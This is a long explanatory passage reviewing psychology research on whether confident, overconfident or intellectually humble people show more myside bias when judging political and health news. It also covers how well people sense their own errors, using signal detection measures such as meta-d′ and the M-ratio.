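Hubeny and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether some kinds of people are generally more biased. In their first study, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines. In the second, 222 people, mostly from the United Kingdom, judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Before the task, everyone completed questionnaires or short tests of 15 traits, from extraversion to belief in conspiracies.

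The researchers expected ten of the traits to predict myside bias. Half of these predictions came from the idea that people protect beliefs and groups they care about. For example, people with low self-esteem should feel more threatened by unwelcome news, and people who identify closely with those who share their views should defend those views harder. The other half, which are the most relevant to a confident character, came from the idea that bias reflects strong prior beliefs.

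| Trait | Expected link with bias | Politics | Vaccines | After adjusting for which side people were on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandiose narcissism | More bias | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.00 for vaccines |
| Need to evaluate | More bias | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.03 for vaccines |
| Intellectual humility | Less bias | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.17 for politics |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Less bias | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.05 for politics |
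| Openness | Less bias | 0.19 | 0.08 | Still significant for politics |

None of the five reliably predicted bias across the two subjects. Openness was significantly linked to bias in the political study, but not in the expected direction. The traits connected with protecting beliefs and groups predicted bias no better. For instance, identifying with like-minded people had correlations of 0.00 and 0.04 with bias.

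In the vaccine study, the correlation between narcissism and bias fell from 0.16 to 0.00 when the researchers adjusted for whether people supported or opposed the vaccines. This would happen if one camp was both more narcissistic and more biased on average, but narcissists were no more biased than others in their own camp. Gawronski and colleagues did not adjust for party in their regression on confidence and political headlines, so it is unclear whether that result would hold after a similar adjustment.

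Few of the participants were narcissists, either. On the narcissism questionnaire, they chose one statement from each of 16 pairs, such as a statement about being a special person and one about being no better or worse than most. The average participant chose only 3.4 narcissistic statements in the first study and 2.4 in the second. The result might have been different in a group with more narcissists.

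Narcissists believed more false claims, but mainly because they were worse at telling true from false (correlations with d′ of −0.24 and −0.23), and in the vaccine study much of this link also disappeared after the adjustment for people's side. In the first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, by contrast, people who rated themselves good at recognising false news were somewhat better at it, so a high opinion of oneself in general is evidently a poor proxy for confidence in a particular skill.

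The need to evaluate, or the tendency to form opinions about everything, may be an even poorer proxy for confidence in one's views, since a person can have many opinions without being confident in any of them.

Hubeny and colleagues asked people how profound they found randomly generated sentences full of impressive but empty words. Finding them profound had little to do with confidence, but it was the trait most consistently linked to bias after the adjustments. People who found the sentences more profound showed less myside bias on politics (a correlation of −0.25, which stayed significant after adjusting for party). On vaccines, the correlation was −0.02, but it became −0.15 after adjusting for people's side. These people were also worse at discerning truth. They may have answered less carefully, since someone who answers at random shows no bias and no discernment.

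With samples of this size, a correlation would need to be about 0.17 in the political study and 0.19 in the vaccine study to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. Suppose a trait's true correlation with bias was 0.11, the same as the simple correlation for confidence in one's views. It would have about a 44% chance of reaching significance in the political study and a 37% chance in the vaccine study, but only about a one in six chance of doing so in both, as Hubeny and colleagues required.

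Their results therefore rule out strong links between these traits and bias, but not links as weak as the one between confidence and bias. If these studies had included confidence in one's views as a sixteenth trait, they would probably not have detected its link with bias either.

### Intellectual humility

Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong, is the trait closest to the opposite of confidence in one's views. Hubeny and colleagues measured it with six statements about questioning one's own opinions and being open to new evidence. Its correlations with bias, −0.09 and −0.08, were in the expected direction but not significant. Combining them gives about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to just above zero. The correlation for politics strengthened to −0.17 and became significant once the researchers adjusted for party.

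In *Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber*, however, Bowes, Costello and colleagues found that people who scored higher on intellectual humility showed less political myside bias. They studied two community samples, of 498 and 477 people. The link held across political topics and ways of measuring bias, and was equally strong on the left and the right. It also remained after the researchers adjusted for general humility, so it does not merely reflect a modest character.

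The two sets of results conflict less than their summaries suggest. If the true correlation were −0.09, Bowes and colleagues would have detected it about half the time with their sample sizes, and Hubeny and colleagues about 30% of the time with theirs. But Bowes and colleagues found the link so consistently that it was probably stronger than −0.09 in their tasks.

The results probably differ because the studies measured bias differently. Hubeny and colleagues used a single measure, the gap between acceptance thresholds, and noted that earlier research on open-mindedness had not used it. Bowes and colleagues used more than one kind of task. A humble person might readily admit that an opponent has a good argument but still have no particular reason to believe a surprising headline that favours the opponent's party. Humility could therefore reduce bias more in weighing arguments than in judging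 claims.

Bowes told PsyPost that the researchers had not recruited political extremists, so the link might not hold among the most committed partisans. Hubeny and colleagues mention a similar suggestion, that actively open-minded thinking might reduce bias for weakly held beliefs but not for firm convictions. If so, such traits would help least on subjects like party politics and vaccines.

It is also unclear what humility questionnaires measure. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intellectual Humility* counts more than a dozen measures, most of which ask people to describe themselves, and notes recent doubts about what such self-reports assess. Someone who never reconsiders their opinions may sincerely believe they often do.

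The average scores give those doubts some support. Participants in both studies by Hubeny and colleagues rated their own humility at nearly 4 out of 5 on average. In the third experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, a different group of Americans from the same recruitment website rated their confidence in their views at about 4 out of 5. Most people apparently see themselves as both confident and humble, and they may be right, since a person can be sure of an opinion and still be willing to hear evidence against it. A low score for humility is therefore not the same as high confidence.

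Even a reliable correlation would not show that humility reduces bias. Bowes left that question open in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, and researchers can answer it only by trying to make people humbler.

### Why might a trait miss what confidence picks up?

Personality traits may predict this bias poorly in part because they are too general. Psychologists have long known that an attitude predicts behaviour best when researchers measure both at the same level of detail. Someone can be unsure about most things but certain about vaccines. A personality questionnaire averages over all topics, so it can miss how confident that person is about the one topic an experiment tests.

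A trait that affects bias only through confidence would have a much weaker correlation with bias than confidence does. For example, if the trait has a correlation of 0.30 with confidence about vaccines, and that confidence has a correlation of 0.17 with bias in judging claims about vaccines, the trait's correlation with bias will be about 0.05. A study would need roughly 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

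But this explanation does not fit the political experiment very well. The confidence question that Gawronski and colleagues used was just as general, yet it predicted bias in judging political headlines. Because participants answered it right after the writing exercise, it may have measured a temporary state as well as a lasting trait.

Myside bias might also vary so much from topic to topic that no general trait could predict it well. Someone who is very biased about gun control may be quite fair about vaccines. Hubeny and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it because their two studies had different participants, so nobody judged both sets of claims.

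Noisy measurement is a less convincing explanation. The measures of bias had reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.70, where 1 means no random error, and the humility questionnaire's reliability was higher. Correcting for the noise in both kinds of measure would strengthen the correlations between humility and bias only to about −0.11 and −0.10.

The 15 measures also didn't directly cover what may be the most relevant trait. Some people are consistently surer of their attitudes than others, whatever the subject, and this tendency is fairly stable over time. It is probably closer to the confidence question that did predict bias than narcissism or the need to evaluate is.

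## Are confident people, and confident judgements, more often wrong?

When people feel sure that a headline is true or false, they are more likely to be right than when they feel unsure. Whether confident people are more accurate depends on what they are confident about. People who rate themselves as good at spotting false news are, on average, slightly better at it, but people who think they did well at a task where everyone was more or less guessing may be slightly worse. The way researchers calculate overconfidence accounts for most of the well-known and seemingly contradictory finding that overconfident people are more susceptible to false news.

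### How much do people overrate themselves?

For *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) recruited two national samples of Americans, about 8,300 people, around the 2018 midterm elections. Participants rated the accuracy of 12 news stories from 1 to 4, shown as they would appear on Facebook. Eight stories were from mainstream outlets and four were false. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating for the false stories from their average for the mainstream ones and converted the difference into a percentile. Participants also estimated their own percentile compared with other Americans at recognising made-up news.

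The average person claimed to be at the 69th percentile, and fewer than 12% placed themselves in the bottom half. 73% of people rated themselves higher than their performance justified. The average overestimate was 22 percentiles, and about a fifth of people overestimated themselves by at least 50.

The 73% figure mainly shows that Americans, on average, rate themselves as better at this than the average American. It is less informative about individuals than it might seem. If everyone had placed themselves at the 69th percentile, about 68% would still have counted as overconfident because they performed below that level.

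People can underestimate their own score and still believe that most others did worse. Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025), in *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, ran a similar study with 593 American adults and 18 headlines about cancer. Participants again ranked themselves too high, at the 62nd percentile on average. But when asked how many headlines they had judged correctly, the median participant guessed one too few.

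How overconfident people are also depends on the test. *The news we use*, a review of the headlines used in psychology studies, describes an experiment by Altay and colleagues that varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83%. People who saw a larger share of false headlines became more overconfident but no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

The 2021 study also found more worrying links between overconfidence and behaviour. Some participants had agreed to let the survey company record their web browsing, and about 7% of them visited at least one false news site shortly after the survey. People at the 95th percentile of overconfidence were about 6 percentage points more likely to do so than people at the 5th, but no more likely to visit mainstream news sites. Overconfident people were also more willing to like or share false stories, especially ones that suited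 their party, and were worse at telling true claims from false ones about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings.

### What an overconfidence score contains

These studies calculate overconfidence by subtraction:

overconfidence = self-rated percentile − actual percentile

Anyone who performs badly will get a high overconfidence score unless they also rate themselves very low. Poor performance could therefore produce everything that overconfidence appears to predict. Suppose that four people share false stories only because they fail to recognise them as false, whatever they think of their own ability.

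| Person | Actual percentile | Self-rated percentile | Overconfidence | False stories shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25 | 60 | 35 | 6 |
| Ben | 25 | 80 | 55 | 6 |
| Cara | 75 | 60 | −15 | 2 |
| Dan | 75 | 80 | 5 | 2 |

Ben is much more confident than Ana but shares no more false stories than she does, and the same is true of Dan and Cara. The correlation between self-rating and sharing is zero. The correlation between overconfidence and sharing is nevertheless 0.93, because each overconfidence score is calculated by subtracting the person's performance from their self-rating.

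The real scores have the same problem, because a high overconfidence score mostly means that someone did badly. The published averages and spreads imply that overconfidence in the first 2018 sample correlated at about −0.81 with performance and only about 0.40 with self-rating.

In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) gave 302 people a set of reflection puzzles, asked how many they thought they had solved, and also tested them on news headlines. People who solved fewer puzzles tended to judge the headlines less accurately, but how many they thought they had solved was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Actual puzzle scores had a correlation of 0.22 with headline accuracy, while estimated scores had a correlation of only −0.02. The correlation of −0.23 between overconfidence about the puzzles and headline accuracy therefore mostly reflects low scores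 rather than high estimates. A mathematics test gave nearly identical figures.

### Which findings survive?

The remedy is to compare people who performed equally well and see whether those with higher self-ratings behave differently. Lyons and colleagues did this by entering self-rating and performance into a regression as separate predictors, and also by calculating how far each person's self-rating was above or below the rating their performance predicted.

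| Outcome | Link with overconfidence | Link with self-rating among equal performers |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting false news sites | More likely | Uncertain; positive, but not significant in most analyses |
| Telling true from false claims about Kavanaugh | Worse | None detected |
| Believing false claims about Kavanaugh | None detected | A wider gap between claims that suited their side and claims that did not |
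| Willingness to share false stories | Higher | Higher, especially for stories that suited their side |
| Sharing true stories in preference to false ones | Less selective | None in most analyses; slightly more selective in one |

The result on sharing false stories holds up best, although the effect is small. People who rated themselves one standard deviation higher were more willing to share false stories, by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The increase was somewhat larger for stories that suited their side. These people were no less selective about what they shared, so they must also have been more willing to share true stories. They seem keener on sharing news in general, which is not the same as being easily fooled.

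The result on false claims about Kavanaugh appeared only when the researchers separated self-rating from performance. On a four-point scale, people generally rated the false claim that suited their side about 0.86 points higher than the one that did not. This gap was roughly 0.12 points wider for each additional standard deviation of self-rating. This fits the correlation between self-rated ability and myside bias in the first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues. But each person rated only one false claim of each kind, and the analysis leaves out the true claims, so it cannot separate thresholds from discernment.

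Lyons and colleagues defend their original measure by arguing that self-rating may look unimportant only because they measured it with two questions, and so less precisely than the score based on 12 headlines. This is possible but not very convincing. Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.73, so their average was fairly consistent (a reliability of about 0.84), and a score based on 12 headlines could easily be noisier.

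The cancer study, which had the same lead author, gives less support to the idea that overconfidence itself matters. Overconfident people were more likely to visit unreliable health websites and were worse at telling real causes of cancer from mythical ones. But among people who discerned equally well, self-rating predicted neither. For beliefs about the causes of cancer, the standardised coefficient was 0.48 for performance and −0.01 for self-rating. Lyons, King and Kaphingst conclude that overconfidence, at least on this subject, is probably a symptom of poor discernment, not a cause of the behaviour.

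The same caution applies to *News Finds Me as the illusion of competence* (2026), a two-wave study of 867 American adults. Some people believe they don't need to follow the news because anything important will reach them through friends and social media. People who believed this more strongly were more overconfident about spotting false news, but the study attributes this to their lower ability. The more overconfident they were, the more they intended to engage with both false and true stories, especially false ones. *I Feel Informed?* (Park and Molla, 2026) describes a related worry that people who come across news by accident become familiar with a subject without understanding it.

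People who rated themselves highly did slightly better in the 2021 study, although it is easily misread as showing the opposite. The original article gave correlations of 0.08 and 0.10 between self-rating and performance, but the 2025 article attributes those figures to false stories alone and gives 0.22 and 0.24 for the full discernment score. The correlation for cancer headlines was 0.25, and the first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues found a similar link between self-rating and truth sensitivity. Self-rated ability therefore does predict skill, but only weakly.

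### Do poor performers know that they are poor?

In the 2021 study, people in the bottom quarter for performance placed themselves at the 63rd or 64th percentile on average. Those in the top quarter placed themselves at the 74th. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect, after David Dunning and Justin Kruger, who described it in 1999. They proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes.

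But the pattern would appear even if people at every level were equally bad at judging themselves. If nobody had any idea how well they had done and everyone guessed the 69th percentile, the bottom quarter would overrate themselves by about 56 percentiles and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 19. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also point to the limits of the scale, since someone at the very bottom can only overrate themselves.

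Luck adds to the problem when researchers use one test both to sort people by skill and to calculate their errors in self-assessment. A person who has an unlucky day looks both less skilled and more overconfident. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) avoided this by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. The usual pattern still appeared, but differences in performance accounted for nearly all of it, and differences in self-insight contributed almost nothing. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (2023), however, describes the statistical explanations as repeatedly debunked, at least as complete accounts of the effect.

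Most people who are bad at spotting false news do not realise it, whichever explanation is right. It is still unclear whether they have less insight into their own ability than everybody else.

Research on political knowledge has had similar difficulties. In 2018 the political scientist Ian Anson found that people who did worst on a short politics quiz rated their own performance at least as highly as those who did best rated theirs. Anson told PsyPost that this was a very artificial way to assess knowledge and confidence, although most studies of the effect do something similar.

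Erika Fulton and colleagues gave 216 people a longer test, with 60 questions on political facts, and asked how confident they were in each answer. Dolan (2026) reported in *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* that participants were slightly to moderately overconfident on average, but the largest group was underconfident or about right. Conservatives were more overconfident than liberals, though not among people who knew a lot about politics. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams summarised this work in *The People Most Confident in Their Political Views Know the Least*, but the title is misleading, because Fulton and colleagues asked people how sure they were of facts, such as who the speaker of the House is, and not how sure they were of their political views.

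*They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much* (Hall and Smith, 2025) found little sign of overconfidence among students in an introductory politics course. Dolan (2025) gives the details in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*. Over 11 semesters, 1,985 students took a 42-question test and rated their knowledge of American politics from 0 to 10. They averaged about 60% on the test and gave themselves modest ratings.

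However, Hall and Smith's main calculation could hardly have found overconfidence in the group as a whole. They sorted the students into fifths, numbered 1 to 5, by test score and again by self-rating, then subtracted one number from the other. Both sets of numbers average about 3, so the difference averages about zero even if every student greatly overestimates what they know. Their second method, based on distances from the average, has the same flaw. The students' modest self-ratings are better evidence, but rating one's knowledge 5 out of 10 has no obvious equivalent test score.

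Confidence can also rise as people learn more. In *Calibrating Confidence*, Jansa, Ringsmuth and Smith (2024) surveyed 1,317 students at the beginning and end of a course on American government. The students' knowledge and their confidence in it both increased, and the gap between the two narrowed.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in general

Banerjee and colleagues compared two kinds of confidence in the same people. They recruited 503 participants through Lucid, a survey recruitment company, and showed them 20 headlines, half of them true. Participants judged whether each headline was true and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 7.

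To measure general confidence, the researchers used a task that Binnendyk and Pennycook had designed to separate confidence from skill. Participants looked at six very blurred images, chose between two descriptions of each, and estimated how many they had identified correctly. The images were so difficult that people's estimates were unrelated to their actual scores. The researchers could therefore use the estimate without subtracting the actual score, which avoids the problem with overconfidence scores.

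The results below show how much discernment changed with each standard deviation increase in confidence. Discernment is the share of true headlines that people accepted minus the share of false headlines that they accepted.

| Kind of confidence | First sample (503 people) | Second sample (498 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 9.6 percentage points wider | 13.3 points wider |
| General confidence | 6.6 points narrower | 1.6 points narrower, not significant |

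Confidence in an answer was a useful sign of accuracy in both samples. In the first, though, it was useful almost only for true headlines. One standard deviation more confidence went with a 9-point higher chance of accepting a true headline, but almost no change in the chance of accepting a false one. So when people in that sample fell for a false headline, they were about as confident as when they correctly rejected one. In the second sample, greater confidence also went with less belief in false headlines.

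The result for general confidence is less certain. In the first sample, people who were a standard deviation more confident about the blurred images were about 5 points more likely to accept a false headline, with little difference for true ones. The second sample, recruited through Prolific, showed no clear effect. Binnendyk and Pennycook also used Prolific, but they found a correlation of −0.28 between people's estimates on the image task and their accuracy on headlines. The link may well exist, but its size seems to vary a good deal between samples.

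It is also unclear how far general overconfidence is a lasting trait. *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025) found that it varied with the situation and that different measures of the same kind of overconfidence often gave different results. *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2026) found a stable core that different measures share. If Li and colleagues are closer to the truth, a few blurred images will be a rather unreliable way to identify confident people.

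Banerjee and colleagues repeated their first analysis with the self-rating questions from the 2021 study. People who rated their ability more highly tended to discern less well, although the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). This appears to conflict with the positive correlations in other samples, possibly because the analysis also included people's confidence in each answer. If people with high self-ratings are surer of their answers, and the answers people are surer of are more accurate, adjusting for that confidence removes some of the advantage that goes with a high self-rating.

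### Why accuracy does not reveal a threshold

A lower acceptance threshold makes a person believe more true claims as well as more false ones. Overconfident people in the 2021 study instead rated false stories as more accurate than other people did, and mainstream stories as less accurate. This pattern mainly indicates poor discernment, which is unsurprising because the researchers identified overconfident people partly by their poor discernment. In the first sample of Banerjee and colleagues, people with high general confidence also believed more false headlines, but not more true ones.

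The results also provide little evidence about myside bias. Half of the headlines that Banerjee and colleagues used were partisan, and their analysis took account of people's politics, but the main article does not give separate results for headlines that fit people's politics and headlines that conflicted with them. Confident people could have been more biased than others without being noticeably less accurate, since bias adds few errors on a balanced set of claims.

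Confidence in one's views followed this pattern in the third experiment by Gawronski and colleagues. None of the studies of overconfidence measured this kind of confidence, and the image task is a poor substitute because people's estimates on it correlated at only −0.08 with intellectual humility. Those who overrated their eyesight were barely less willing than others to admit that their opinions might be wrong.

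Even the accuracy of someone's confident answers doesn't show how biased they are. In signal detection theory, people feel surer of an answer when the claim's plausibility is further from their threshold for calling it true. For someone with a d′ of 1 who sees equal numbers of true and false claims, the unbiased threshold is 0, measured from the midpoint between the bell curves for true and false claims. With that threshold, a claim that barely passes, at 0.2, has a 55% chance of being true, while one that passes easily, at 1.5, has an 82% chance.

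Now suppose this person lowers the threshold to −0.5 for claims that suit their side. A congruent claim that exceeds the threshold by 0.2 then has a 43% chance of being true, and one that exceeds it by 1.5 has a 73% chance. The person is now too ready to believe their own side at every level of confidence, but their confident answers are still much more accurate than their hesitant ones.

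## Do people know when their judgements are likely to be wrong?

People are usually less confident in their wrong answers about the news than in their right ones, and Banerjee and colleagues found that confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. Across political news overall, Democrats and Republicans seem about equally good at sensing when they might be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether Republicans get worse at this when a claim challenges their politics. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who are worse at sensing their own errors show more myside bias.

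### Confidence as distance from the threshold

In signal detection theory, people are most sure about claims that seem far more or far less plausible than their acceptance threshold, and less sure about claims close to it. Researchers model a confidence scale by adding cut-offs on each side of the threshold. Dobbs and colleagues used a four-point scale, which needs three extra cut-offs on each side. They also grouped ratings of 3 and 4 as high confidence and 1 and 2 as low, which leaves one extra cut-off on each side.

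The model predicts that people will be less confident when they are wrong, even if they never notice a mistake. False claims seem less plausible on average, so those that pass the threshold tend to pass it narrowly. If someone judges 80% of true claims and 80% of false claims correctly (d′ = 1.68), the true claims they accept are on average 1.19 standard deviations above the threshold, compared with 0.56 for the false claims they accept.

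The better people are at telling true claims from false ones, the more their confidence in right answers exceeds their confidence in wrong ones. Simply comparing the two would therefore make knowledgeable people look more self-aware than they are. Meta-d′ and the M-ratio correct for this.

### Two people who are equally accurate

Suppose Ella and Finn each judge 200 true and 200 false claims and get 80% of each kind right. Both say they are highly confident about 55% of their answers.

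| Person | Highly confident when right | Highly confident when wrong | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 63% | 23% | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.0 |
| Finn | 59% | 39% | 1.68 | 0.84 | 0.5 |

Ella is highly confident in about 19 of her 80 mistakes and Finn in about 31 of his. To see how far each of them falls short of the ideal, imagine someone who bases confidence only on a claim's distance from the threshold and loses no information in doing so. If this ideal rater has no general lean towards "true" or "false", and is highly confident whenever a claim is more than a distance t from the threshold, then:

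share of right answers with high confidence = Φ(d′/2 − t) / Φ(d′/2)

share of wrong answers with high confidence = Φ(−d′/2 − t) / Φ(−d′/2)

The function Φ reverses z, converting a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 1.68 and a t of 0.84, the formulas give 63% and 23%. These match Ella's figures, so her confidence falls as much as it should when she is wrong.

No value of t gives Finn's figures if d′ is 1.68. If d′ can vary too, there are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is a d′ of 0.84 and a t of 0.70. This d′ is Finn's meta-d′, the truth sensitivity an ideal rater would need for their confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as Finn's does. Such a rater would judge only 66% of claims correctly, while Finn judges 80% correctly.

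Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, or metacognitive efficiency:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Lisi (2023), in *Navigating the COVID-19 infodemic*, explains that a person with an M-ratio of one half could have given equally informative confidence ratings with only half the knowledge. If Finn were equally confident in his right and wrong answers, his meta-d′ and M-ratio would both be zero. A negative meta-d′ means that a person is more confident when wrong than when right.

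The M-ratio can also be higher than 1. Geers and colleagues note that people may have a hunch they did not use in their answer, or think further about a claim before rating their confidence.

### Good insight does not prevent confident mistakes

A person's M-ratio is separate from their average confidence. Suppose Gina is as accurate as Ella and Finn but calls herself highly confident much more readily, whenever a claim is more than 0.3 from her threshold. She will be highly confident in 88% of her right answers and 63% of her wrong ones. Her M-ratio is 1, twice Finn's, yet she makes about 51 confident mistakes to his 31.

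Dobbs and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that people who mistake misinformation for truth know they might be wrong. Their participants had a high average M-ratio, so confidence was lower for wrong answers than for right ones by nearly as much as the model predicts. But Gina's M-ratio is even higher, and she is highly confident in most of her errors. Average confidence in wrong answers would more directly test whether people doubt their mistakes.

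Even a person with a large myside bias can have a perfect M-ratio, because if they lower their threshold for congruent claims, they also measure their confidence from that lower threshold. The mathematics therefore doesn't require bias and low insight to go together, though they might in real people.

### What happened when partisans rated their confidence?

Geers and colleagues analysed survey answers from 1,191 Americans, which Garrett and Bond had collected in 12 waves over six months for their 2021 study of conservatives' political misperceptions. Dolan (2024), in *Conservatives exhibit greater metacognitive inefficiency, study finds*, describes how Garrett and Bond chose the claims. Every two weeks between February and July 2019, they picked 20 political stories that were spreading widely on Facebook and Twitter, half of them true, and summarised each in a short statement. Democrats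 and Republicans recruited online rated how each statement would affect their feelings about the parties if it were true, and the researchers used these ratings to decide which side it favoured.

People's insight was close to ideal overall. Before running the final analysis, Geers and colleagues decided to treat any average M-ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 as practically equal to 1. They estimated a 99.9% probability that the true average was in that range. They had expected people to have less insight than this into political claims, and expected Republicans and people at the political extremes to have less insight than others. None of these predictions held across the full set of statements.

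The researchers' predictions about personal characteristics were no more accurate. People who put more faith in their intuition about facts had slightly better insight, not worse (a correlation of 0.08), as did older people (0.13). Insight had no detectable link with how much people said they needed evidence before believing something.

But Republicans and conservatives had considerably less insight into their judgements of claims that challenged their politics. Their confidence predicted less well whether they were right, even after accounting for how well they told true claims from false ones. Democrats and liberals did not show the same weakness. According to Dolan, it was most pronounced among people with extreme conservative views.

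Dobbs and colleagues found no sign of this weakness among 500 Democrats and Republicans recruited through Prolific. The average M-ratio for all 140 headlines was 0.86, and it did not differ detectably by party, age, gender or education. However, party accounted for about 26% of the variation in discernment (d′), with Democrats scoring higher.

On the politically balanced set of 64 headlines, Republicans had slightly higher M-ratios than Democrats. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but party accounted for only about 1% of the variation. The gap, estimated from the published figures, was roughly 0.06, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Strong partisans also had slightly higher M-ratios than weak ones, though Dobbs and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

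The Republican advantage may not be real. Dobbs and colleagues had estimated each person's M-ratio separately, which is imprecise with so few headlines. They also divided the balanced set into pro-Democrat and pro-Republican headlines and estimated the M-ratio for each party as a group, which works better with small numbers. In that analysis, the parties did not differ significantly on either kind of headline.

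| | Geers and colleagues | Dobbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,191 Americans, including independents | 500 Democrats and Republicans |
| Claims | 20 viral stories in each of 12 waves, 2019 | 140 headlines, 2022, with a balanced set of 64 |
| Average M-ratio | Almost certainly between 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.86 |
| Party difference overall | None detected | None on the full set; Republicans about 0.06 higher on the balanced set |
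| Claims that challenge people's politics | Lower insight among Republicans and conservatives | No clear difference between the parties |

### Why might the results differ?

In both studies, party made little difference to insight overall. The results differ for claims that challenge people's politics, perhaps partly because the researchers defined such claims differently. Dobbs and colleagues considered only which side a headline favoured. In their main analysis, Geers and colleagues also considered whether each statement was true. They called a statement "discordant" if it was false and favoured the person's side, or true and favoured the other side.

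Discordant statements are the ones a biased person tends to get wrong. If someone's truth sensitivity is the same for congruent and incongruent claims, then:

d′ for discordant claims = truth sensitivity − myside bias

The confident person in the first section's example had a truth sensitivity and a bias of 0.99 each, so their d′ for discordant claims would be zero and their M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, would be meaningless. If their bias were slightly smaller, d′ would be just above zero, and dividing by it would greatly magnify any error in meta-d′.

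This could have affected conservatives more, because their d′ was already markedly lower than liberals'. But it can't easily explain the whole result. When Geers and colleagues sorted the statements only by which side each favoured, as Dobbs and colleagues had, conservatives again had lower M-ratios for incongruent statements than for congruent ones.

Geers and colleagues tried 12 combinations of definitions and measures, and found weaker insight on the right in 11 of them. The exception measured insight by subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing meta-d′ by d′. All 12 combinations used the same people's answers, so the 11 results are not independent confirmations.

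Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ can give a different impression of the same answers than dividing meta-d′ by d′, which gives the M-ratio. Suppose a group has a d′ of 1.20 and a meta-d′ of 1.05 for one set of claims, and a d′ of 0.30 and a meta-d′ of 0.15 for another. The difference is −0.15 both times, but the M-ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Geers and colleagues chose the M-ratio in advance, so they did not pick it to get a positive result, but the conclusion depends somewhat on that choice.

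The studies also used different claims. Dobbs and colleagues adapted headlines from mainstream news and fact-checking websites and tested them in a pilot study. Participants found them fairly easy and judged about 80% correctly. Geers and colleagues used the claims that were spreading fastest, and their participants were only poor to moderate at telling true from false. Guigon, Geay and Charpentier (2026), in *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration*, argue that confidence often doesn't match accuracy in complicated information environments. Conservatives may therefore know when they are likely to be wrong about easy headlines that challenge their politics, but not about more confusing ones.

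The mix of claims could also create a difference between the parties. Geers and colleagues found that people's M-ratios were substantially higher for statements that had started as satire than for others. If the false stories that favoured one party included more satire, its supporters and opponents would face different tests of insight. Dobbs and colleagues used a balanced set that equalised how strongly true and false headlines favoured each side, but the headlines may still have differed in how ambiguous they were.

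Sampling is another possible reason. YouGov, a polling company, matched its sample to the American population, while Prolific's volunteers may be more used to judging claims and rating their own confidence. Only 27% of the people in the 2019 survey completed all 12 waves, but Geers and colleagues found little difference in insight between them and everyone else, so dropouts probably don't explain the result.

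Dobbs and colleagues could also have missed a weakness among Republicans. Their balanced set had only 32 headlines favouring each party, and they removed 40 people with negative or extreme M-ratios before comparing the two kinds of headlines. A negative M-ratio can arise by chance, but it can also mean that someone really is more confident when wrong. Removing these people makes the average more stable but excludes some of the people with the worst insight.

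The small Republican advantage in one study is too fragile to cancel out the weakness found in the other, but that weakness needs to be replicated with new claims before it can be treated as true of conservatives in general. Fischer and Fleming, in *Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains*, list political symmetry as unresolved, although Fischer co-authored the study that found the asymmetry. IWM's *Metacognition and political attitudes* describes a follow-up project at a German research institute, with Geers and others from the original team. This time they expect overconfidence at both ideological extremes and no systematic difference between liberals and conservatives.

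### COVID-19 and conspiracy theories

People can be worse at telling when they are wrong about one subject than about another, even when they know more about the first. In April 2021, as Britain was coming out of its third national lockdown, Lisi asked 1,689 people to rate 14 statements about COVID-19 and 14 about general science on a scale from extremely confident that the statement was true to extremely confident that it was false.

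| Subject | d′ | M-ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1.67 | 0.82 (0.77–0.86) |
| General science | 1.05 | 0.98 (0.91–1.05) |

People were better at telling true statements about COVID-19 from false ones, but their confidence was less informative than it should have been. The result barely changed when Lisi excluded the 19% of people who believed the Chinese state had spread the virus as a weapon. In an earlier study of German citizens' knowledge of climate science, the M-ratio, which is 1 when confidence is as informative as people's accuracy predicts, was only 0.47.

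Lisi attributes the lower insight to misinformation, which could make people less sure of accurate statements or more sure of false ones. Fischer and Fleming cite evidence that, for climate change, the main problem is too little confidence in accurate knowledge. But insight is not always lower on contentious subjects. The Americans in the 2019 survey had nearly ideal insight into political news as a whole.

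People with better insight into their COVID-19 knowledge were more willing to get vaccinated, supported restrictions more and reported following the rules more closely. These links remained after Lisi adjusted for d′, education, voting and other characteristics. Insight into general science did not reliably predict any of these attitudes or behaviours.

The choice of statements makes this result hard to interpret. Lisi struggled to find accurate statements that discouraged protective behaviour, so the true statements tended to support public health advice. Someone who distrusted the advice might accept these statements hesitantly and reject some of them with great confidence, which would lower their M-ratio. Their M-ratio would then partly reflect their opinion of the advice, not only how well they sense their mistakes. This would also explain why insight into general science did not predict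 the same attitudes.

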